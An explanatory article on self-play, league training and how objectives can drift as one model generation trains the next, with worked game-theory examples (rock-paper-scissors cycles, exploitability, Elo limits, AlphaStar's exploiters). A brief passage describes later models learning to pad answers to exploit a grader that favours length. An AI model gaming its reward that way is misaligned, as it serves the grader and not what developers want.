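# Self-Play, League Training and Objective Drift Across Model Generations

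## How one model trains the next, and what can change on the way

Self-play is a machine learning method in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is one of several methods in which one version of a model helps to train the next. League training draws opponents from a population of current and past agents. Population-based training runs many models side by side and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The best-known results come from games such as Go, chess and poker. Developers of large language models now use related methods, and *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the supply of good human-labelled training data is close to its limit.

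Designers specify what they want at the start of such a chain. After that, much of each new version's training data comes from an older version. The original purpose can survive this process, become clearer, or be lost.

A generation is one version of a model in the chain. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, the boundary between generations was sharp because only the best player so far produced training games, and a new version took over after beating it by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, dropped this test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that updates continually and always plays with its latest parameters. In this kind of continuous training, a generation is a saved checkpoint. *Acquisition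 of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines million-step runs in which a newer network took over the training games every 1,000 steps, making about a thousand generations in each.

### Opponents, problems, labels and judgements

An earlier model can supply a later one with opponents, problems, labels or judgements. Opponents are the classic case. AlphaZero is given only the rules, starts from random play, and learns only from games against itself.

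In areas such as mathematics and programming, where there is no opponent, a model needs problems to train on. *J-Zero* (2026) starts from one language model and has it play both a Challenger, which writes increasingly difficult tasks, and a Solver, which learns to answer them. A label (or target) is the answer that the later model learns to reproduce. A pseudo-label is a label that a model produced and that training treats as correct. A common way to choose one is by majority vote, in which the model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer counts as right. Fan and colleagues let the voting model read a source document, then train the same model to reach the answer without the document. They discard questions on which the votes disagree too much.

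Judgements are scores or rankings of answers, such as the scores a Judge model gives the Solver's responses in *J-Zero*. A single commercial model can supply problems, labels and judgements. The AI company Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses its constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, to construct conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which can be used to train future Claude models.

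Using one model for several roles is convenient but risky. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that when the model that answers and the model that evaluates share weights, their biases correlate. The Judge is then likely to approve an error that the Solver makes with confidence.

### Rewards, games and distances

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and adjusts to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, each action is a possible next piece of text. The reward is a number, and in pure reinforcement learning the designers' goals affect the policy only through that number.

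*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of some terms from game theory. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In the same game, both players reach it by choosing at random with equal odds.

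Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is defined as D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a reference model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, and a newly trained model answers "yes" nine times in ten. The divergence of the new model from the reference is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Developers often subtract a multiple of this number from the reward to keep the model they are training close to the reference. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice in language-model training. The choice of reference matters a great deal, because if each generation uses its immediate predecessor, the models can end up far from the original even when every step is small.

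### Four things that can come apart

The stated objective is what the designers want the system to do, such as win at chess. The training signal is the reward, label or target used to update the model. The effective objective is what that signal rewards in practice, given the current opponents, problems or judge. Learned behaviour is what the model does after training.

AlphaZero shows why the signal needs a name of its own. For each position the network outputs move probabilities **p** and a predicted result v. Before each move in a training game, a search looks ahead from the position and returns better move probabilities **π**. At the end, the rules score the game as z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

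l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the prediction towards the real result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps the network's parameters θ small. The score z comes from the rules of chess, which no network can alter, but the target **π** comes from a search that the network itself guides. So even in this clean case, the model produces part of its own training signal.

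*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) formalises the effective objective. Let φ(v, w) measure how well agent v does against agent w. With the opponent w fixed, φ_w(v) is a function of v alone, and so an objective. A different opponent gives a different objective. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore describe self-play as posing and mastering a sequence of objectives rather than optimising one specified in advance.

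In an invented example, a chess program always earns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In some position it can play a solid move or set a trap. Against strong opponents, the solid move draws and the trap loses. Against weak opponents, the trap wins four times in five and otherwise loses, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, compared with an assumed 0.3 for the solid move. If a share p of the training opponents is weak, the trap averages 1.6p − 1 and the solid move 0.3p, so the trap is the better choice when p is above about 0.77.

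If weak opponents replace strong ones, the rules and scoring stay the same, and the program plays exactly as before until its next update. But the effective objective shifts from rewarding solid moves to rewarding traps.

Something similar happens in odds chess, where the stronger player starts without a piece. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested an engine playing without its queen against a fixed opponent. It won 23% of the time when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800, and only 25% at 20,000. With more search, it played like an ordinary top engine, choosing moves on the assumption of good replies, which is a poor way to beat a weaker player from a bad position. When Joshi's algorithm stopped improving the opponent's simulated replies after a set number of visits, the engine won 82% of the time at 20,000 positions. This result concerns search during play, but Lc0 (2024),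 the project behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, applied the same idea to training. It fine-tuned a network on knight-odds games against an engine that emulates strong human play, and reported a large gain in strength and a spectacular playing style.

The opponent matters less in some games. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each agent has a rating f and the result of v playing w is f(v) − f(w). The same v is then best against every w. The trap does not meet this condition, because its value relative to the solid move depends on the opponent. In games with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, there may be no best agent.

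Behaviour can also change while the signal and the effective objective stay the same, if two choices are about equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero runs that differed only in their random seed. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two runs ended up giving about 90% probability to Black moving the knight to f6, and the other two gave nearly as much to moving the pawn to a6. According to chess theory, there is no major difference between these replies. Each run also had its own opponents, so the effective objectives were not identical, but nothing here suggests that any run had stopped optimising for winning.

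Finally, the training signal can change while everything else stays the same. Scoring a win, draw and loss as 1, ½ and 0 instead of +1, 0 and −1 gives the value prediction new targets for draws and losses but doesn't change how strategies rank. Scoring them as 1, 0 and 0 can change the ranking, because a draw is then worth no more than a loss and a program in a bad position has no reason to play for one. AlphaGo Zero optimised the probability of winning, which was harmless because its games had no draws. AlphaZero switched to optimising the expected result.

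For each of the three, "preserve", "sharpen" and "drift" mean something different.

| | Preserve | Sharpen | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Equally good answers earn the same reward or label as in the first generation | Rewards or labels separate good from bad more accurately | Rewards or labels begin to favour answers that the designers would reject |
| Effective objective | The strategy that pays best still serves the stated objective | Stronger opponents or harder problems expose errors that used to cost nothing | The strategy that pays best now serves the stated objective less well |
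| Learned behaviour | Results on a fixed outside test hold steady | Results improve, or the model concentrates on the better of its existing answers | The model moves towards conduct that the stated objective ranks lower |

As a model's behaviour sharpens, its range of choices often narrows. AlphaZero starts training with equal weight on White's twenty possible first moves, which gives an entropy (a measure of spread) of 4.32 bits. In three runs, McGrath and colleagues found that the entropy had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits after a million steps. This narrowing is welcome as long as the discarded moves were bad.

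Behaviour is the easiest of the three to measure. Bhatia and colleagues put 550 questions on contested topics to successive checkpoints of language models and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They define drift magnitude as the change in the probability of a stance between two checkpoints. On immigration, one small Llama model's probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38 during its first stage of fine-tuning, mostly in the first tenth of the training steps. Drift magnitude includes shifts that the designers wanted. A shift counts as objective drift only if it moves the model away from what they wanted, and judging that requires a written record of their aims.

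### Neighbours of drift

Forgetting happens when new training overwrites an earlier ability, without anything in the training loop beginning to favour a different result. In a related failure, optimisation itself breaks down. Chen and colleagues describe work by Lin on code-writing models whose success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes nearly to zero, even though the reward came from a verifiable test throughout and remained correct. In practice, forgetting can be hard to separate from a change in objective. When a chess program no longer faces a certain attack, its effective objective changes first, and it then forgets the defence because it has stopped practising it.

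Drift requires something in the loop to change, so exploiting a reward that was flawed from the start is a different problem. If a grader has always preferred long answers, later generations will get better at padding, but the gap between what the grader rewards and what the developers want stays the same. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a fixed proxy that one optimiser exploits from a loop in which the model that writes the tasks changes together with the model that solves them, and can speed up its failure.

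Developers may also change the objective on purpose. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) covers AlphaZero's play under altered rules of chess. A program that plays a new variant well has not drifted, because its developers chose the new rules. Anthropic's constitution is less clear-cut. The company deliberately replaced a list of standalone principles with a longer text that explains its reasons, but it also asked earlier Claude models for input on the draft, so those models had a way, however small, to influence the stated objective.

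The literature uses "drift" more loosely. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) is about an agent that departs from its assigned goal during a single task, with no later generation involved. Fan and colleagues use "objective drift" to describe what can happen when a question-writer is rewarded most for questions that the current solver gets right half the time. Suppose the solver succeeds on 45% of the questions. They are slightly too hard, so the question-writer's update makes them easier. Meanwhile the solver improves and now succeeds on 57% of the same questions, so the update should have made them harder. The effective objective has shifted even though the reward formula has not changed. The shift is mild, because the designers meant the target to follow the solver, and the problem is that the question-writer lags behind.

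### What has to stay outside

Chen and colleagues distinguish improvement against a fixed external evaluator from loops in which the system also rewrites its own criteria. They rank checks from strongest to weakest: formal proof checkers, running the code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. They find that self-improvement has been strongest where the check is strongest, though they present this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

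Experiments by Pu and colleagues suggest, for one kind of task, that control over which problems enter training can matter more than control over the score. Their model wrote small Python programs and learned to predict the output. When a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even if the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%, even with an external reward based on executing the code, because the training pool filled up with programs that had no definite output. In a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, the execution-based reward still worked without the filter, but the agreement-based one did not.

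A training loop may also stop improving if too many of its parts are fixed. *J-Zero* trains its Judge alongside the other roles because a frozen judge stops being useful once the Solver has learned every distinction that the judge can make. But a loop with no fixed parts may lose its objective. Which parts must stay outside the models' influence for the objective to survive?

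## Why beating the previous version is not the same as improving

In self-play on a game, the models cannot influence the rules or the scoring, but they do influence the opponents, which help set the effective objective.

Naive self-play, the simplest version of the method, starts with an agent v₁. The training program freezes a copy of v₁ as the opponent and searches for an agent v₂ that beats it. Then v₂ becomes the opponent, and the program searches for a v₃ that beats v₂. This repeats until the computing budget runs out, and the last agent is the result. The program never compares an agent with anything older than its immediate predecessor.

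We can run this on rock-paper-scissors, scoring +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In this example, the first generation always plays rock.

| Generation | Always plays | Against its predecessor | Against generation 1 | Against generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | Draws | Loses |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | Wins | Draws |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Draws | Loses |

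Suppose generation one always plays rock, generation two paper, generation three scissors, and generation four rock again. Each generation beats its predecessor in every game, yet generation four is identical to generation one and loses to generation two. The training signal was correct throughout, since paper does beat rock, but the effective objective changed from beating rock to beating paper to beating scissors, and then back to beating rock. Game theorists use the term non-transitivity for cases where A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C.

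### Strength and cycles

The payoff function φ(v, w) of Balduzzi and colleagues is antisymmetric, meaning that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). A positive value is a win for v. One way to build it is to take the probability that v beats w and subtract ½. They prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

Here f(v) is v's average result against the population, and c(v, w) is the remainder. For each agent, c averages to zero across opponents, so anything the agent gains from c against some opponents it loses against others.

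In an invented example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If a game against oneself counts as even, the ratings f are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. Based on these ratings alone, A would have an edge of 0.2 over C and win 70% of their games. The cyclic part subtracts 0.3 from that edge, so A wins only 40%. Naive self-play that starts from A will move to C, because C is the only agent that beats A, even though A is the best agent on average and C is the worst.

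The disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues has no transitive part at all. Each agent is a point in a disc, with two coordinates, and the payoff is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Put rock at (1, 0), paper at (−0.5, −0.87) and scissors at (−0.5, 0.87). Then:

- paper against rock scores (−0.5)(0) − (−0.87)(1) = 0.87
- scissors against paper scores (−0.5)(−0.87) − (0.87)(−0.5) = 0.87
- rock against scissors scores (1)(0.87) − (0)(−0.5) = 0.87

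Halving all the coordinates keeps the cycle but shrinks each win to about 0.22. The agent at the centre, (0, 0), draws with every other agent.

Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in this game, but it always holds in a purely transitive one. Even in a transitive game, self-play is more useful than training against a fixed opponent. Once an agent wins nearly every game against a much weaker opponent, further improvement hardly changes its win rate, so it has almost nothing to learn from. An opponent of equal strength avoids this problem, which is an advantage in games like chess and Go.

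### Exploitability

If wins over the predecessor can mislead, something else has to measure progress. Exploitability is how much an opponent trained specifically against a strategy can win from it. In a symmetric game where a draw counts as zero,

exploitability(v) = max over w of φ(w, v)

An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. An agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because always playing paper against it wins half the games and loses a quarter. An agent that plays all three moves equally often has an exploitability of zero.

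Many games give the two players different roles, so the general formula looks at each player in turn. For a pair of strategies x, where player i receives the payoff uᵢ,

exploitability(x) = ½ Σᵢ [max over xᵢ′ of uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)]

The bracket is what player i could gain by switching to a best response while the other player, written x₋ᵢ, doesn't change strategy. The sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) applies this measure to Kuhn poker, a three-card toy version of poker. Random play has an exploitability of 11/24. Equilibrium play has an exploitability of zero, even though the player in the first seat loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because of the disadvantage of that seat.

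In the disc game, an agent can beat its predecessor at every generation and still become more exploitable. If the disc has a radius of 1, an agent's exploitability is its distance from the centre, because its worst opponent sits on the rim a quarter turn away. An agent could start at a distance of 0.5 and, at each generation, move by a tenth of its current distance from the centre, in whichever direction most improves its score against its present self. That direction is always at right angles to the line to the centre, so the agent spirals slowly outward. After 32 steps it loses to the first generation, and after about 140 its exploitability has doubled to 1.

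If each step also moves the agent 1% of the way towards the centre, with everything else unchanged, the spiral turns inward and exploitability halves in about 140 steps. In both runs, every generation beats the one before it.

In large games nobody can compute exploitability exactly, because finding the true best response means going through the entire game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates it by training an opponent with search and reinforcement learning. The opponent learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including an AlphaZero agent. Such an estimate is only a lower bound, because a better opponent might still exploit an agent that the trained one could not. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends using the same exploiter with the same settings on every agent in a comparison.

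### What a single rating leaves out

Developers more often report an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. It gives each player one number R and predicts that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of games. Suppose each generation wins 64% of its games against its predecessor, and the developers calculate ratings from those games alone. The rating rises by 100 points per generation and reaches +3,000 after thirty, whether or not the agents are cycling through the same strategies.

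Testing every agent against every other removes that illusion, but the resulting Elo ratings can still hide improvement. In a pool of three agents that always play rock, paper or scissors, all three get the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds in matches whose results are certain. An agent that mixes the three moves equally also gets that rating, even though its exploitability is 0 and each of the others has an exploitability of 1. A training run that went from always playing rock to perfect play would therefore show no change in rating.

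Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player cases in which this happens. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If each pair plays once, player 1 averages 1.1 wins and player 2 averages 1.4, so Elo rates player 2 higher even though player 1 is favored against both opponents.

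Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's rating, although rock's play has not changed. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of fixed agents varied significantly in practice as the set of opponents changed. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging as one remedy, which weights opponents by the Nash equilibrium of the pool so that duplicates don't change the ratings.

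Poker programs can place highly in competition and still be easy to exploit. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested several programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in that year's computer poker competition. All were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Those that grouped similar cards to simplify the game lost more than three big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand to their worst-case opponent.

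Elo is still useful where the cyclic part is small, because the rating then leaves out little. Bertrand and colleagues also fitted a model with two numbers per player to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. The results were fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. The strategy video game StarCraft II looked less transitive, even when they kept only pairs with more than 200 games. It is impossible to tell from the rating alone when the cyclic part is large.

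### Responding to the average

An old remedy for cycling is to respond to the history of opponents' play rather than only to the latest opponent. In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player keeps a count of the other's moves. In each round, both players choose the best response to an opponent who plays each move as often as it has appeared so far. Robinson proved in the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

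The players' moves need not settle down. In rock-paper-scissors, after a round of rock the best response is paper, until paper is common enough in the record to make scissors better, and the cycle continues. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, analyse a version with one extra opening move that rules out ties. In the q-th trip round the cycle, the players repeat the three moves 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 times. That is 35, 36 and 37 rounds in a row on the tenth trip, and 305, 306 and 307 on the hundredth. Each move's overall share approaches a third, but the current move is always a single one that an opponent could beat every time.

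Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Karlin conjectured that the gap to equilibrium after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this even for play without ties, using a game with ten moves available to each player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3). Abernethy and colleagues then constructed, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k), so no single exponent holds for every game. When k = 4, each player has 20 moves to choose from, and reducing the gap to a tenth of its size requires about 10,000 times as many rounds.

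Other learning methods share this behavior with fictitious play. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that for a large class of learning methods, the average strategy converges while the latest one cycles or behaves chaotically. For games whose payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, they give a general way to convert such a method into one whose latest strategy also converges.

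The usual adaptation for neural networks is fictitious self-play, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as training an agent against a uniform mixture of all previous policies. However, the classical guarantee applies to the average strategy, and developers usually want to deploy one agent. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour, so playing the average strategy would mean keeping the old agents and drawing one at random for each game.

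### OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and then beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions. The games against past versions were meant to prevent what the paper calls strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

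The system did not pick past opponents uniformly. Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and its probability pᵢ of selection was proportional to e^qᵢ. Every ten iterations the current version joined the pool, with a score equal to the highest one there. When the current agent beat version i, that version's score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions. When the current agent lost, the score stayed where it was. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how seldom some versions play, since a version that comes up half as often loses twice as much per defeat. As a result, versions that the agent beat easily faded from training, and those that still gave it trouble kept returning. During rapid progress nearly all the old versions faded. When progress slowed, the agent faced a wider range of them.

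After the match against OG, OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, partly to find out whether unusual play could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it in a total of 42 games. Those defeats are better evidence of how exploitable it was than the win rate, but they give only a lower bound, because most teams had little time to look for a weakness.

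It is less certain that the 20% prevented collapse. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details of the system without experiments to isolate their effects. Smaller studies give some support. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trained agents in simulated badminton, later checkpoints usually but not always beat earlier ones, and progress seemed to stall later when opponents were drawn from a broader range. *VGC-Bench* (2025) found no clear winner among training methods for competitive Pokémon, although fictitious play was the most reliably strong.

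Ordinary reinforcement learning may cope with cycles better than the rock-paper-scissors example suggests. The best evidence for this comes from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025). They wrote software to compute exploitability exactly in five large games with hidden information and carried out over 7,000 training runs. Methods derived from fictitious play and two other game-theoretic algorithms failed to outperform generic ones such as PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five.

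A plausible reason is that it takes small steps rather than jumping to a full best response, and that developers commonly add a reward for keeping some randomness in the policy, as OpenAI did. This reward works much like the 1% pull towards the centre of the disc, and Cai and colleagues list such regularisation among the techniques that make the latest strategy converge. However, the disc favours this method because its centre is the equilibrium, whereas random play is not the equilibrium in poker, so too strong a pull towards it would keep the agent from playing as well as it could.

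### Where the cycles are

An agent's skill may also affect how much cycling it meets. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy share a shape that is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of non-transitivity. Players of middling skill use many styles that beat one another in cycles. Near the top, few styles remain viable, and the better player mostly wins.

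To measure the shape, they find a Nash equilibrium among all the agents in a sample and group the agents it uses into the first cluster. They then remove these agents and repeat the process with the rest. A cluster's place in the order indicates its strength, and its size indicates non-transitivity. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies form one cluster, whereas in a purely transitive game each cluster holds a single agent.

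They applied this to nine sets of agents. Eight came from small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, with about 1,000 agents per game. The ninth was 900 StarCraft II agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar, which trained in a league. In all nine sets, the clusters were largest at middling strength. Two games did not fit this pattern. One was the disc game. The other was Blotto, a game theorists invented to study how players divide resources, where the clusters did not shrink at the highest strength because strong play requires mixing more and more strategies.

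There is also a mathematical argument that the middle must be wide. Suppose each player can send the other n bits through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the game then contains about 2ⁿ strategies whose results against one another can match any table of wins and losses, including one that forms a single long cycle. The strategies identify themselves in their opening moves, then play to the result the table assigns. For full-size Go, this gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A player trying to win would not play this way, so the proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that training will encounter them.

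The evidence for the narrow top comes from samples of agents, which have clear limits. The agents for the small games came from two kinds of tree search, with varying depth and random seeds. Some were designed to try to lose, to fill in the bottom of the shape. Deep search plays almost perfectly on a tiny board, so the strongest agents may have had little room to differ. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the StarCraft data show the geometry that AlphaStar's training produced, which may not be the geometry of StarCraft itself. AlphaStar's early agents look like deliberate losers because later agents trained to beat them, while the early agents never trained to defend themselves. More generally, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems worse than another may belong to a cycle whose third member is missing from the sample.

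Evidence from human games does not depend on how programs are trained. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in one billion games between people, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In the chess data, non-transitivity is highest at the rating with the most players. The study interprets this as a sign of how hard chess is, but cycles could also be easier to find where there are more players. Human games also cover only a small part of what a program might play.

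If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why plain self-play was enough for some systems and not for others. Using search or starting from human games places an agent at a high skill level, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in. An agent that starts lower needs a more varied set of opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this with their sampled agents. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Larger ones improved before they got stuck, and above a critical size the process reached the best agent in almost every game. But in the disc game no size was enough, and in real games there is no practical way to calculate the critical size in advance, because that would require searching the whole game tree.

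## League training and what each part of it adds

A large population protects against cycles only if its members play differently enough. League training tries to ensure this by training some agents purely to find weaknesses in others. DeepMind developed the method for StarCraft II, where each type of unit beats some types and loses to others, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the project, even fictitious self-play (training against a mixture of all past versions) did not produce strong agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the league that produced them. Its agents finished above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official server.

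### Three kinds of agent

StarCraft players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units and buildings. For each race, the league trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, for a total of twelve learning agents. All of them started as copies of a network trained to imitate human games. At intervals, the training program froze a copy of a learning agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

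| | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions while the current ones are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
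| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who tried to rebuild the system in *TStarBot-X*, estimate that 2 billion steps took about 12 hours, so a main exploiter had about a day to find a weakness before starting again.

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use, so they have to do well against everyone. An exploiter gets the same reward for winning, but it faces different opponents, so its effective objective is different and it doesn't have to do well against everyone. A main exploiter can succeed with a reckless early attack that most players would stop, if the current main agents can't stop it. Once a copy of that exploiter is in the league, the main agents keep meeting the attack until they learn to defend against it. DeepMind compares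 exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to become good all-round players themselves.

League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no player in the league can beat. These strategies may have obvious weaknesses, since no main exploiter trains against them. Resetting an exploiter's parameters pushes it to find new weaknesses in its opponents, because it would otherwise tend to refine its last successful attack.

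### Choosing opponents

Playing every member of the league equally often wastes many games on opponents that the learner almost always beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents according to how difficult they are. If x_B is the learner's probability of beating opponent B, then the learner plays B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so when p is larger. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength.

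Suppose a learner has three possible opponents and p = 2. The default weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing each by their total of 0.90 gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

| Opponent | Learner's win rate | Equal sampling | Hardest first, (1 − x)² | Similar strength, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| B | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

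If the learner then improves to an 80% win rate against C, C's weight drops to 0.04 and B is the opponent in 83% of the games. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the second weighting, because a learner learns little from games it has almost no chance of winning.

The weighting matters most when a single rare strategy beats the learner. In a league of 100 players, the learner might beat 99 of them 90% of the time and always lose to the last. With equal sampling, it plays that opponent in 1% of its games, and learning to win all of them would raise its average win rate by only one percentage point. With the default weighting and p = 2, it plays that opponent in about half of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the scheme as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result, whereas fictitious self-play maximises the average. They chose it because in a game with many cycles,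 an agent with a high average win rate can still be easy to exploit.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part adds by running smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss playing Protoss, for 10 billion steps. They rated the main agents with Elo against a fixed set of test opponents, playing 11,000 games for each rating. Their Elo formula uses base e where the chess formula uses base 10, so a gap of 100 points represents a smaller difference in strength than it would in chess.

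They also scored each league as a whole with relative population performance, a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues. It treats the choice of a player as a game in its own right. One side picks a member of league A and the other picks a member of league B. If M is the table of A's win probabilities, and **p** and **q** are the two sides' mixtures at the Nash equilibrium, the score is

RPP(A, B) = **p**ᵀ M **q**

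*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a population with rock and paper always beats one with only scissors, because it can always pick rock. If the second population has both rock and scissors, the first does best by picking rock two-thirds of the time. It then scores 67%, counting draws as half a win, compared with 50% for an even match.

A league of main agents alone produced an Elo of 1,540 and a relative population performance of 6%. Adding main exploiters raised these to 1,693 and 35%, and adding league exploiters as well raised them to 1,824 and 62%.

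The population score rose much more steeply than the Elo rating, but it does not measure how exploitable the main agent is. The population includes the exploiters, so their strategies can raise the score even if the main agent has learned nothing from them. The Elo gains are better evidence about the main agent, but the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, which may favour an agent that has practised against similar ones.

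Adding exploiters also means training more agents, which takes more computing power. Han and colleagues left league exploiters out of their system. They suspect that AlphaStar's main agent would have done about as well if it had played its own past versions instead of league exploiters, but they did not test this.

A second set of experiments used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. It measured forgetting as each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

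| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only (naive self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half past versions, hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

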